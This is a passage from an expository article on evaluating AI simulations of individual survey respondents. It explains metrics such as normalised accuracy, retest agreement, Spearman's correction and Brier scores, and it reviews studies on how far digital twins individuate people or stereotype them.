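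where $A$ is the simulation's accuracy and $R$ is the person's retest agreement. It is easy to misread 85% as the share of answers the simulations got right. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI clones of people's personalities, still cites the figure but explains that it is not a raw agreement rate. It also points out that the study measures only how well recorded answers correspond, and not, for instance, whether people who know the participant would recognise the clone.

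The team later removed the overlapping questions and corrected several mistakes in the analysis. The GPT-4o simulations then matched 65.6% of answers, for a normalised accuracy of 83%. The current version of the paper reports raw accuracy alongside retest agreement and gives the ratio of the two only in the supplement.

Dividing the current version's 72.8% by 79.5% gives 92%, which sounds close to perfect. But the modal answer, which takes no account of the individual, already earns 59.3/79.5, or 75%. Another way to score the simulations is to ask how far they get from the modal-answer baseline $M$ towards retest agreement:

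$$\frac{A-M}{R-M} = \frac{72.8-59.3}{79.5-59.3} \approx 67\%$$

On this scale the simulations built from demographics get about 5% of the way.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Divided by retest agreement | Share of the distance from modal answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
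| Fine-tuned on interviews and surveys | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns come from the same data. A company selling simulations based on demographics could advertise 76%, a critic could reply that the simulations showed almost nothing about the customer, and they would both be right.

The modal-answer baseline may be too harsh for some purposes. It requires knowing the most common answer, which is possible only if someone has already asked the question, and people often use a simulation because nobody has. This matters little for questions from an existing public survey. On the 132 questions that appeared in both the 2022 and 2024 rounds of the General Social Survey, the most common answer in the 2022 data matched 56.3% of participants' answers, almost as many as the most common answer among the participants themselves (57.2%).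 For a new question, a model that can work out what most people would say is useful. But a client who is paying for a description of Maria should know if the model is only describing what most people would say.

Cohen's kappa, another common score, allows for chance agreement question by question:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers that match, and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance, given how often the simulations and the participants choose each option. A system that gives everyone the same answer gets a kappa of 0, however popular that answer is. On political attitudes and votes, kappa was 0.16 for simulations given demographics, 0.28 for those given interviews and 0.41 for those given interviews and surveys, compared with 0.56 for participants' own retest. The raw accuracies look much closer together, at 62%, 67%, 71% and 78% respectively.

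### Why retest agreement is not a ceiling

It is tempting to treat 79.5% as the best score any system could achieve, on the grounds that nobody can predict Maria better than she predicts herself. This is a mistake. Suppose that each time a pollster asks her a yes-or-no question, Maria says yes with probability 0.8, regardless of what she said before. She gives the same answer twice if she says yes both times or no both times:

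$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

If a person answers yes to a question 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, she gives the same answer on two occasions 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A system that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time. Its normalised accuracy, which is its accuracy divided by her rate of agreement with herself, is therefore 0.80/0.68, or 118%.

The same holds for questions with more options. If she chooses option $k$ with probability $p_k$, her expected retest agreement is $\sum_k p_k^2$, and the best possible prediction, her most likely answer, is right with probability $\max_k p_k$. Since no $p_k$ is greater than the largest one,

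$$\sum_k p_k^2 \;\le\; \max_k p_k \sum_k p_k \;=\; \max_k p_k$$

A good enough system can match a person's answers more often than she matches her own on a retest. A retest compares two answers that both vary by chance, whereas the system can always predict her most common answer. The best possible accuracy equals her retest agreement only if she always gives the same answer or gives each of her possible answers equally often.

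Normalised accuracy sometimes exceeds 100%. When participants were asked whether they had a supervisor at work, the GPT-4o simulations matched 83% of their answers. Participants repeated their own answers less often than that, so the normalised accuracy was 105%.

Normalised accuracy is also misleading for people who have no view. Someone who flips a coin on a yes-or-no question repeats her answer half the time, and any prediction about her is also right half the time, so the system scores 100% even though she has no opinion to describe. On a typical question in Converse's survey, where about 65% of people took the same side twice, a system that guessed at random would score 0.50/0.65, or 77%.

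The calculation for Maria assumes that her second answer does not depend on her first. Real participants may remember what they ticked two weeks ago and repeat it, which raises retest agreement. Park and colleagues' participants were more consistent than published reliability estimates for the same survey questions on 108 of 131 questions. Those estimates came from Americans interviewed three times at two-year intervals. The team thinks the difference may be partly due to memory and partly due to participants answering online without an interviewer. If so, 79.5% is a demanding standard. But nobody knows how far that is from the highest score a system could reach, so "67% of the way to retest" does not mean that a system has captured 67% of what there is to know.

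### Spearman's correction

Correlations allow a better-founded adjustment, which the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. Random variation in people's answers weakens the correlation between those answers and anything else, including a perfect prediction. Spearman's correction estimates what the correlation would be without it:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

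Here $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between the predictions and the answers, $r_{yy}$ is the correlation between people's first and second answers, and $r_{xx}$ is the correlation between two runs of the same simulation.

Random variation in both sets of answers lowers a retest correlation, but when answers are compared with a steady prediction, only one set varies randomly. If each answer is a fixed attitude plus random error, and the retest correlation is 0.76, then a system that predicted everyone's attitude exactly would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.76}$, or 0.87, with a single set of answers. A system's correlation should therefore be divided by 0.87, because dividing by 0.76, as normalised accuracy would suggest, corrects too much.

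Park and colleagues found a retest correlation of 0.76 on survey questions with ordered options. The simulations built from interviews and surveys had a correlation of 0.64 with participants' answers, or 0.74 after Spearman's correction. Dividing 0.64 by the retest correlation instead would have given 0.84. On yes-or-no questions, the correction raised the correlation from 0.76 to 0.82. These correlations are estimates for the continuous attitudes assumed to lie behind the ticked options. For the five personality traits, the correction raised the correlation from 0.86 to 0.88. The normalised correlation the team originally planned to report was 1.00 for those traits, which would suggest that the simulations were as good as a retest. Averaging a separate ratio for each person probably inflated it, because anyone with a very low retest correlation has a tiny denominator.

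The correction depends on the errors being random and unrelated to each other. If participants remember their first answers, the retest correlation is too high and the correction is too small. If a simulation reflects something temporary, such as a bad mood that affected all of a participant's answers that day, the correction is too large.

The correction also discounts random variation in the model. When the team ran the interview-based simulations twice, GPT-4o gave the same answer 79% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 96% of the time. On questions with ordered options, the correlations with participants' answers were 0.51 for GPT-4o and 0.57 for Opus before correction, and 0.65 and 0.66 after. The corrected figures suggest that the two models extract about the same amount of information from an interview. A single run of GPT-4o will still give worse predictions than a single run of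 Opus.

Spearman's correction applies to a whole set of predictions and can't correct individual ones. It also has no equivalent for plain accuracy, so it can't turn 72.8% into a "true" percentage.

### Scoring stated probabilities

Accuracy also ignores how sure a system is. If Maria says yes with probability 0.8, a system that gives "yes" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 100% both count as predicting yes, although neither describes her well. The Brier score, which weather forecasters use, compares the stated probability with what happened. For a yes-or-no question it is

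$$B = (q - o)^2$$

where $q$ is the probability that the system gives to "yes" and $o$ is 1 if the person says yes and 0 if she says no. Lower is better. If the system gives 80% for Maria, its average score is $0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2$, or 0.16. If it gives 100%, the average is 0.20, and if it gives 50%, it is 0.25. The system does best by stating her actual probability, so it gains nothing from exaggerating its confidence.

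Park and colleagues had the model state probabilities for 200 participants and report the results as a skill score:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{B}{B_{\text{ref}}}$$

The reference forecast gives everyone the same probability for each answer, equal to the share of the whole sample that chose it. A skill score of 0 means no improvement on that forecast, and 1 means a perfect forecast. The simulations scored 0.03 when based on demographics, 0.21 when based on interviews, and 0.28 when based on both interviews and surveys.

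The simulations built from demographics, interviews and surveys were all well calibrated. When they gave an answer a 70% probability, people chose it about 70% of the time. The demographic simulations were the best calibrated, but a system can be well calibrated without distinguishing between people. If 60% of voters favour a rent cap, a system that gives every voter a 60% chance of favouring it is perfectly calibrated. The interviews and surveys mainly improved resolution, which is how far the forecasts separate people who will answer differently.

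A good Brier score doesn't show whether a probability reflects a person's wavering or the system's uncertainty about that person. Suppose a system gives "yes" an 80% probability for each of 100 people, and 80 of them say yes. The score is the same whether each person says yes four times in five, or 80 always say yes, 20 always say no, and the system cannot distinguish the two groups.

### What matching answers can hide

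Even a perfect score would show only that a system can reproduce the answers people ticked. The wording or order of the questions may have shaped those answers, and a retest with the same questionnaire won't reveal this. In the Cold War experiment on question order, the two versions produced very different answers, but a twin could get a perfect score by matching the answers to either one. Participants could also repeat their answers when retested on either version, so high retest agreement would not show which version to trust, if either.

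Insincere answers cause a similar problem. A bogus respondent who ticks "agree" throughout can do the same two weeks later. Her retest agreement will then be excellent, and a twin that learns the habit will score as very accurate.

Asking people to come back for a second round removes some careless respondents, but it also makes the results look better. Of the 1,458 people whom the survey firm invited back, 1,052 completed the second round. The others had done worse on checks of whether they understood the games. Park and colleagues also built simulations of most of these people from interviews and surveys. The simulations matched 68.3% of their first-round answers, compared with 72.8% for those who returned. A retest-based score therefore describes people who are somewhat easier to predict than the full group of recruits.

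Some of what a system predicts may also be specific to the day the person answered. When the team scored the same predictions against participants' second set of answers, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 68.5% with interviews, and from 72.8% to 70.7% with interviews and surveys. The survey answers in the prompt came from the same occasion as the hidden ones, so they may have helped partly by showing how the person was answering that day, rather than their lasting views.

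A retest also can't distinguish a slip from a change of mind. Over two weeks this probably matters little on average, since the comparison with the longer surveys suggests that few participants changed their views. It matters a great deal for someone like Maria, who reads a briefing on the rent cap and turns against it. If the company scores her twin against her first answer, a prediction of 4 is correct. Her later answer of 2 counts only as a failure to repeat herself, which lowers her retest agreement and so raises the twin's normalised accuracy, even though its description of her is out of date.

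## Telling the person apart from their group

A description can come close to a person's answers because it comes close to almost everyone's. Individuation is how far a description distinguishes a person from others, especially those with the same demographics. A system has to give different people different answers to beat the modal-answer baseline, but it may well do so by giving one opinion to every renter in her thirties and another to every retired homeowner. Its description of Maria would then contain no information about her beyond her age and the fact that she rents.

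### Closeness and order

Suppose four people rate their support for the rent cap from 0 to 10. Two renters answer 7 and 8, and two homeowners answer 6 and 7. Researchers often score numerical predictions by their average distance from the answers, as a share of the scale:

$$\text{closeness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\hat{a}_i - a_i|}{\text{range}}$$

This score often goes by the name of accuracy, but unlike the share of exact matches it gives credit for near misses.

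Suppose four people answer 7, 8, 6 and 7. A system that predicts 7 for all of them is off by half a point on average, so it scores 0.95, although it doesn't distinguish between them. Another system predicts 5, 6, 4 and 5. It scores only 0.80 because every prediction is two points too low, but it gets the order of the four people and the gaps between them right, so the correlation between its predictions and their answers is 1.

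Correlation can also flatter a system. Suppose one knows only who rents, and predicts 7.5 for both renters and 6.5 for both homeowners. Its correlation with the answers is 0.71, even though it treats the two renters as the same person. To find out whether a system distinguishes people within a group, a researcher can subtract the group's average from each prediction and each answer before correlating them:

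$$r_{\text{within}} = \mathrm{corr}\left(\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}}_{g(i)},\; a_i - \bar{a}_{g(i)}\right)$$

Here $g(i)$ is the group that person $i$ belongs to, and the bars mark group averages.

| Predictions for answers of 7, 8, 6 and 7 | Closeness | Correlation across all four | Correlation within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0.95 | none | none |
| 7.5, 7.5, 6.5, 6.5 | 0.95 | 0.71 | none |
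| 5, 6, 4, 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

("None" means that the predictions don't vary, which leaves the correlation undefined.)

Closeness and correlation come apart because a prediction can go wrong in its level, its spread or its order. With squared errors, these add up exactly:

$$\text{mean squared error} = (\bar{\hat{a}}-\bar{a})^2 + (s_{\hat{a}}-s_a)^2 + 2\,s_{\hat{a}}\,s_a\,(1-r)$$

The bars are now averages over everyone, $s$ is a standard deviation and $r$ is the correlation across people. The system that predicts 5, 6, 4 and 5 has all of its error in the first term, the level. A pollster who learned the true average could fix it by adding two points to every prediction. The system that always predicts 7 has the right average and all of its error in the second term, and adjusting the level would not identify which renter answered 8.

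A correlation calculated across one person's answers can be high even if the system can't tell that person from others. Suppose Ana and Ben rate three proposals from 0 to 10. Ana gives 9 to mending the roads, 6 to the rent cap and 2 to closing the library, and Ben gives 8, 3 and 1. A system predicts 9, 5 and 1 for both. Its correlation with each person's three answers is at least 0.97, because both like good roads and want to keep the library. But it predicts the same 5 on the rent cap for Ana, who is mildly in favour, and Ben, who is against. The personality correlations in the interview study by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, are calculated across each person's five traits, so a high value doesn't show that the simulations can tell people apart.

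### The Columbia digital-twin study

A team based at Columbia University has run one of the broadest tests of individuation, using a public dataset that Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe in *Twin-2K-500*. They surveyed Americans in four waves in early 2025, and 2,058 people completed all four, each spending nearly two and a half hours in total. The first three waves contained 500 questions, of which 279 measured personality and 85 tested reasoning and knowledge. The rest covered demographics, attitudes to money, classic experiments on biased judgement and whether people would buy 40 products at various prices. The final wave repeated the experiments and purchase questions to measure retest agreement.

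Twins built from these data scored 72% on held-out answers, or 88% of the participants' own retest score, but nobody had yet checked whether demographic personas would have done as well.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Between April and June 2025 they invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. They registered in advance the basic scoring method and 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms, willingness to share particular news articles and likelihood of applying for a job. They gave the language model GPT-4.1 each participant's full record from the dataset, about 128,000 characters, and had it answer the same new questions.

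| What the model knew | Closeness | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.63 because a scale limits how wrong an answer can be. If someone's true answer is at the midpoint, a random point on the scale is on average a quarter of the range away, which gives a closeness of 0.75. Most of the twins' score can therefore be reached without information about anyone. The full record improved closeness by 0.014 over a model given no information about the person, and by 0.002 over demographic personas, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

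The correlations are more favourable to the twins. They were positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, and giving the model the full record clearly raised them. (The model that saw only the question scored above zero because some participants received different versions of the same question.) But 0.2 is a weak correlation, corresponding to about 4% of the variation between people, and much of it was available from demographics alone.

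Random variation in the participants' answers probably doesn't explain most of this weakness. Even if the retest correlation of a typical outcome were as low as 0.5, Spearman's correction would raise the correlation only from 0.20 to about 0.28.

Peng and colleagues tried other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 that they fine-tuned on the dataset. The best correlation from any set-up was 0.23. A summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well. All these models date from 2025, so newer ones might do better. The twins were relatively good at ranking people on personality and social judgement, but worse on politics and on questions where one answer looks more respectable than the others.

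For one outcome, participants' ratings of how much they felt they lacked control, correlation improved far more than closeness. Using the full record instead of demographics alone raised the correlation between predictions and ratings from 0.11 to 0.56, but raised closeness only from 0.89 to 0.91. To explain how this can happen, Peng and colleagues imagine two people with the same demographics who rate themselves 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Demographic personas might give both of them 3, and digital twins might give them 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the twins' predictions show which person feels less in control.

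### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and described five distortions. They call the most basic one insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than the participants' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were also closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person (an average distance of 17.5% of the scale) than to the person's own answers (25.2%).

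Low variation in a system's predictions is not always a fault, though. Suppose a system gets the average right and its predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with people's answers. Its squared error is lowest when the standard deviation of its predictions is a fifth of that of the answers. If the answers have a variance of 1, the mean squared error is then 0.96. Making the predictions vary as much as the answers, without improving the correlation, would increase the error to 1.6. A system that has little information about Maria should therefore stay near the average, provided it discloses this. Peng and colleagues suggest measuring progress by comparing the spread of twins' answers with that of people's answers. But a system can increase its spread by answering at random, so matching people's spread is evidence of individuation only if the correlation rises as well.

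Stereotyping is the second distortion on the list. The twins' answers were only 0.132 away from those of demographic personas, about half as far as they were from the actual participants' answers. This suggests the model relied heavily on the 14 demographic traits and made little use of the other answers.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the twins. Suppose someone's settled position is 5 out of 7, but she ticks 4 on some days and 6 on others, and a demographic persona gives 4.5. A twin that always answers 5 describes her about as well as possible, yet it is half a point from the persona and a full point from whatever she ticks. Two outputs of one model may also be closer together because they share that model's biases. The twins were only negligibly closer to people's answers than demographic personas were, which is better evidence that the twins relied on stereotypes.

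Peng and colleagues report a representation bias: the twins' closeness was lower for people with less education and lower incomes, and for those whose political views or religious attendance were far from the middle. These people may also be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to AI. Park and colleagues found that when simulations used both interviews and surveys, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups was 2.7 percentage points, while the gap in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers was 3.5 points. The results for income were similar. Religious attendance was the exception, since the richer data widened the gap from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

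The remaining two distortions shift many people's answers in the same direction. The twins had ideological biases that don't fit on a left–right scale. Their answers showed more trust in other people than the participants' did, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and more comfort with hiring algorithms and targeted advertising. The twins were also hyper-rational, meaning that their answers showed more knowledge and better reasoning than those of the people they represented. On questions with correct answers, the twins tended to get everything right.

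In one experiment the twins did not show a default effect, the human tendency to stick with whichever option is already selected, but they showed a strong one in a well-known published experiment. The model's training text probably included the published result, so when a twin behaves like its human counterpart in a famous experiment, the model may just be reproducing that result.

### Stereotyping as an error about one person

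A stereotype can be accurate about a group and wrong about one of its members. Suppose 80% of the renters in Maria's district support the rent cap. A system that predicts support for every renter will be right 80% of the time, which may be better than it could do by guessing at individual differences. But it will be wrong about every renter who disagrees with the majority, including Maria, who stopped supporting the cap after she read the briefing. If the system ignores what she says and relies on the fact that she rents, it will get her view wrong no matter how many questions she answers.

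A researcher can check whether a simulation agrees more with the person or with a prediction from the person's demographics. Park and colleagues did this with their newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Simulations built from participants' short self-descriptions agreed more with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 percentage points. Those built from interviews and surveys agreed more with the person, but only by 3.6 points.

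They also repeated the comparison with a model that knew nothing about the person, using 200 participants. On these questions, simulations based on demographics matched the generic model's answers more often than the person's (75% versus 61%). Simulations based on interviews and surveys matched the person's answers more often than the generic model's (73% versus 64%).

This is nearly the opposite of what the Columbia team found. The newer model and the interviews may explain part of the difference, but the questions probably matter too. Park and colleagues predicted General Social Survey answers partly from other answers to the same survey, while the Columbia team predicted opinions about hiring algorithms from personality tests and puzzles. The extra information also didn't help Park and colleagues on a similarly distant task, predicting choices in games for money. A twin that tells a person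 apart from their group on familiar survey topics might therefore predict only the group's typical views when a client asks about something new.

Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that Pew Research Center's digital twins were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. The twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers nearly universal. When a group's twins agree more than its members do, the twins must misdescribe some members. If 98% of the twins agree with a statement but only 80% of the members do, at least 18% of the members have a twin that gives the wrong answer.

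Other systems make the opposite mistake and understate the differences between groups. In a study published by the survey company Verasight, Morris and colleagues found that a commercial system pulled its estimates for every party's supporters towards an even split. It missed real poll results by 13.8 percentage points among Democrats, 11.7 among Republicans and 10.4 among independents. For the whole population it was off by only 6.6 points, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out when the groups were combined. A correction that shrinks differences between groups would therefore help with systems that exaggerate them but make this one less accurate.

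Some economists vote publicly on policy questions, which gives researchers an unusual chance to compare a group's opinion with its members' opinions. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) uses 45,983 votes by 179 prominent economists on 885 propositions. Gürdal and Torul told 15 language models to answer as an expert economist and compared each model's answer with the economists' most common vote. The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, matched it on 65% of the propositions, and the worst, Grok 4.1, on 45%.

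The economists voted with the most common answer only 52% of the time, so a model could match that answer on every proposition and still be wrong about a particular economist's vote nearly half the time. The models gave the most common answer more often than the average economist did. This makes them useful to a student who wants to know the profession's usual answer, but of little use to an editor who wants to know what a named economist thinks.

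The models also did worse when the economists disagreed. Their errors were larger on recent propositions, but about three quarters of that trend disappeared once Gürdal and Torul accounted for how divided and uncertain the panel was, and the rest was indistinguishable from chance. Some of the extra error on divided questions is unavoidable, because the most common answer may have received only 40% of the votes, which makes it an arbitrary target. But divided questions matter most for describing individuals, because when nearly all economists agree, the group's answer is already a good guess about each of them.

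The models' answers showed little sign of these divisions. The models chose "strongly agree" on about 0.1% of propositions, while the economists chose it in 13% of their responses. Yet the models reported more confidence (7.5 out of 10, against the economists' 5.8). Some models lowered their confidence on divisive questions, but Grok 4.1 hardly did.

### Opinions that fit together too well

A simulated person's opinions can also be more consistent with each other than a real person's are. Suppose Maria supports the rent cap but also wants lower taxes and tougher sentences for burglary. A system that has learned that these opinions rarely go together may predict the first correctly but get the other two wrong, because it infers them from the first. Lauderdale and colleagues attributed 42% of the variation in people's policy answers to lasting departures from what their ideology predicts, and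 an overly consistent simulation leaves these departures out.

In three American surveys, Bang and colleagues found that opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and healthcare for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in models given demographic personas as in real people. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most recent closed model they tested, exaggerated these correlations the most. It answered all of a persona's questions at once, while the other models answered them one at a time, and this may have made its answers more consistent with each other.

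Asking the model for more diverse opinions did not solve the problem. Adjusting the answers so that each party's totals matched real polls did not solve it either, because the totals for each question contain no information about which opinions the same person holds.

Bang and colleagues cite work by Shi and Haupt on simulated philosophers, whose answers were also too strongly correlated from one question to another. The simulations overstated coherence even for people who might be expected to hold unusually coherent views. Training the model on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimisation, only partly corrected this.

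Bang and colleagues got more realistic results by giving each persona its own lasting departures from the party line. Over ten days, real respondents switched sides on 8.1% of questions. These personas did so on 7.4%, compared with 15 to 18% for the usual remedies with the same model. However, the team drew the departures at random, without looking at anyone's answers. The simulated public has a realistic mix of opinions, but it could have that mix even if every description of an individual were wrong. A persona with Maria's demographics is no more likely than before to share her particular departures.

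Information about the actual person can reduce over-consistency without this drawback. Park and colleagues compared simulations built from demographics with those built from interviews and surveys on eight measures of distortion that earlier research had proposed. For each one they calculated how much of the gap between the demographic simulations and the real participants had closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{D - S}{D - H}$$

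where $D$ is the value for demographic simulations, $S$ the value for simulations with interviews and surveys, and $H$ the value for the participants.

| Measure | Demographics | Interviews and surveys | Participants | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
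| Distance between the distributions of answers, in scale steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Average correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Share of all variation that lies along one dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to participants | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
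| Excess rationality in games for money | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The three measures of consistency (the correlation between questions, the share of variation along one dimension and the correlation with ideology) improved most. But attitudes still correlated with each other nearly twice as strongly in the richer simulations as in the participants. Excess rationality didn't improve. The median improvement was 53.5%, and none of the distortions disappeared.

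Fine-tuning a smaller model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers raised the median to 69%. Fine-tuning it on demographics and the same answers gave only 28%, so most of the improvement depended on detailed information about each person.

Most of the eight measures describe a sample as a whole, and a system could score better on some of them by adding the right kind of randomness. Park and colleagues also matched each simulation with its own person and found that accuracy rose. Without that finding, the results would not be evidence that the simulations capture the person rather than the group. They also point out that good predictions for each individual can still add up to a population with too little variety and overly tidy opinions.

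### How much a statistical model gets from the same data

The Columbia results would count less against digital twins if no other method could predict the answers either. Peng and colleagues tested this with XGBoost, a widely used statistical method that combines many small decision trees. They gave it the same 500-question records that the twins had and trained a separate model for each of 106 outcomes, using some participants' answers to predict those of the others.

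To rank people as well as the twins did, XGBoost needed the answers of about 180 participants. With fewer, the twins did better, although they had seen no one's answers to the question. Even with 650 participants to learn from, its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that much of the weakness lies in the records, which may say little about what someone thinks of hiring algorithms, and that the language model made fair use of what they contained. (A different method or a larger sample might find more in them.)

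The defence is weaker on closeness. XGBoost needed only about 75 participants to match the twins, probably because a few dozen real answers are enough to estimate the average, which the twins often got wrong. On a typical outcome, the twins' average answer differed from the participants' by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that a sample of about ten people would give a similarly rough estimate.

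The strength of this defence depends on what the client needs. A campaign deciding which residents to visit first can use a weak ranking, especially if the alternative is to survey 180 of them about a new question. It could also survey a few dozen residents and use their answers to correct predictions that are too high or too low overall. Neither the ranking nor the survey would justify telling a journalist that Maria is a 4 on the rent cap. The ranking is too weak to place any one person, and the survey adds nothing about her unless she is in it.

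## Asking the person whether the description is right

Maria can also read a description of her view and judge whether it is right. If she thinks it is, she endorses it. Researchers measure endorsement as the share of people who accept the descriptions they read, or as the average rating people give those descriptions.

One argument for asking Maria is that she knows things no questionnaire recorded. "Maria opposes the rent cap" could match every answer she has given and still leave out that she would support a cap on large landlords only. She would notice the omission, but it would not affect a score based on her questionnaire answers.

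The other argument is that she has standing to object, because the description is about her and she may have to answer for it if others believe it. If she says it is wrong, a company doesn't address her complaint by replying that its twins match 73% of people's answers. She may be mistaken, since her first-person authority has limits, but her objection still deserves an answer.

### Rating, choosing and editing

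Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, used ratings to test a method for condensing many people's opinions into a few statements. They had 100 Americans write at length about abortion and used GPT-4o to turn the responses into five statements, each meant to express a whole viewpoint. Another 100 people then rated how well each statement captured their own view. The seven options ran from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6), with "well" at the midpoint so that people could distinguish broad agreement from a close fit.

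The researchers matched each statement to 20 people so as to maximize the average rating. Of the 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", though none of them had contributed to the statements. People can therefore strongly endorse a description that contains no information specific to them.

Matched statements received an average rating of 5.31, compared with 2.74 across these five and five others that GPT-4o had written by a simpler method. This gap exaggerates the fit, because Fish and colleagues used people's ratings to decide which statement to match them with. If everyone had picked numbers from 0 to 6 at random, the highest of their five ratings would have averaged

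$$6 - \sum_{k=1}^{6}\left(\frac{k}{7}\right)^5 \approx 5.27$$

(The limit of 20 people per statement would lower this slightly.) The real ratings were not random. When people in the first group had rated two sample statements differently, GPT-4o used their written views and other ratings to identify the higher-rated one correctly 87% of the time. Matching by ratings is reasonable if the aim is to find statements that cover a population. But a test of descriptions of individuals would have to choose each person's statement based on what she wrote, before asking her to rate it.

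The wording of the question also matters. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced OvertonBench, a test of how many of the public's viewpoints a model's answer covers. Each of 1,208 Americans wrote their view on three questions, then rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 for how far their perspective was "represented in this response". The researchers grouped people by which of the other participants' statements they agreed with, and counted a viewpoint as covered if its group's average rating was at least 4. By this standard, the models covered 35% to 41% of viewpoints.

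An answer that gives Maria's perspective one paragraph out of five can represent that perspective, but it describes her poorly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that asking whether an entire response represents one user's view often favours one-sided responses over those that present several views. This preference is a drawback when measuring coverage of different views, but a test of how well a response describes one person needs it.

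Some people also give higher ratings than others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict a person's ratings from what they had written and how they had rated other answers to the same question. Its average error was 0.66 points, compared with 0.70 for averaging the person's ratings of the other seven answers. A rating of 4 may therefore reflect how generous the rater is, or how similar the eight answers were, more than the text itself.

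Instead of rating descriptions, people can choose between them. This prevents a generous person from approving everything, but they may choose a description only because the alternative is worse. People can also edit a description until they are satisfied with it. Their edits show what they thought was wrong, but someone who changes nothing may be satisfied or may just want to finish.

### The AI writing study

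In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each considered three political proposals. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own version from the rating, the reasons or the full paragraph. The researchers told participants to edit this version until it reflected their opinion, then asked which paragraph they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone.

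Writers edited the AI's paragraph 23% of the time, usually only slightly. They preferred it to their own in 2,835 of 4,503 cases (63.0%), preferred their own in 708 (15.7%) and had no preference in the rest. In 1,477 cases (52.1% of the 2,835 and about a third of all cases), they said they preferred the AI's paragraph because it reflected their opinion better.

Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of each writer's own paragraph with their impressions of the AI's paragraph, including any edits. They left out cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph.

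| Readers' impression | Change with the AI's paragraph, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Extreme in political opinion | +4.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Open to changing their view | −0.8 |
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Relevant | +8.7 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Hopeful | +9.1 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Excited | +4.2 |
| Angry | −3.7 |
| Disgusted | −3.5 |
| Fearful | −0.7 |

(Another passage of the paper gives the change in extremity as 4.3.) Readers also guessed that the writers were more privileged. The odds that readers placed a writer in a higher category were 5.3 times as high for education and 4.4 times as high for income, and the odds that they thought the writer was a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high.

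The AI's paragraphs made writers seem more alike. Writers whose own words sounded unconfident (at the 10th percentile) gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those at the 90th percentile gained 2.6. The changes were largest when the model had little information, averaging 10.5 points across 20 scales when it received only the agreement rating and 4.8 points when it rewrote the full paragraph.

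These impressions affected how readers behaved. In a follow-up study, readers could entrust up to 20p to a writer, and they gave an average of 1.56p more to writers who had used AI. In another study, the AI's paragraphs shifted readers' opinions by 1.41 points more than the writers' own paragraphs did. Both effects were larger for paragraphs where AI had changed readers' impressions the most.

### False endorsement, clearer statement or change of view

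The writers wanted only some of these changes. They rated their acceptance of AI making their writing clearer at 80.8 out of 100, but their acceptance of AI making their political stance seem more extreme at only 35.0. One possible explanation is that they endorsed false descriptions, but there are at least two others.

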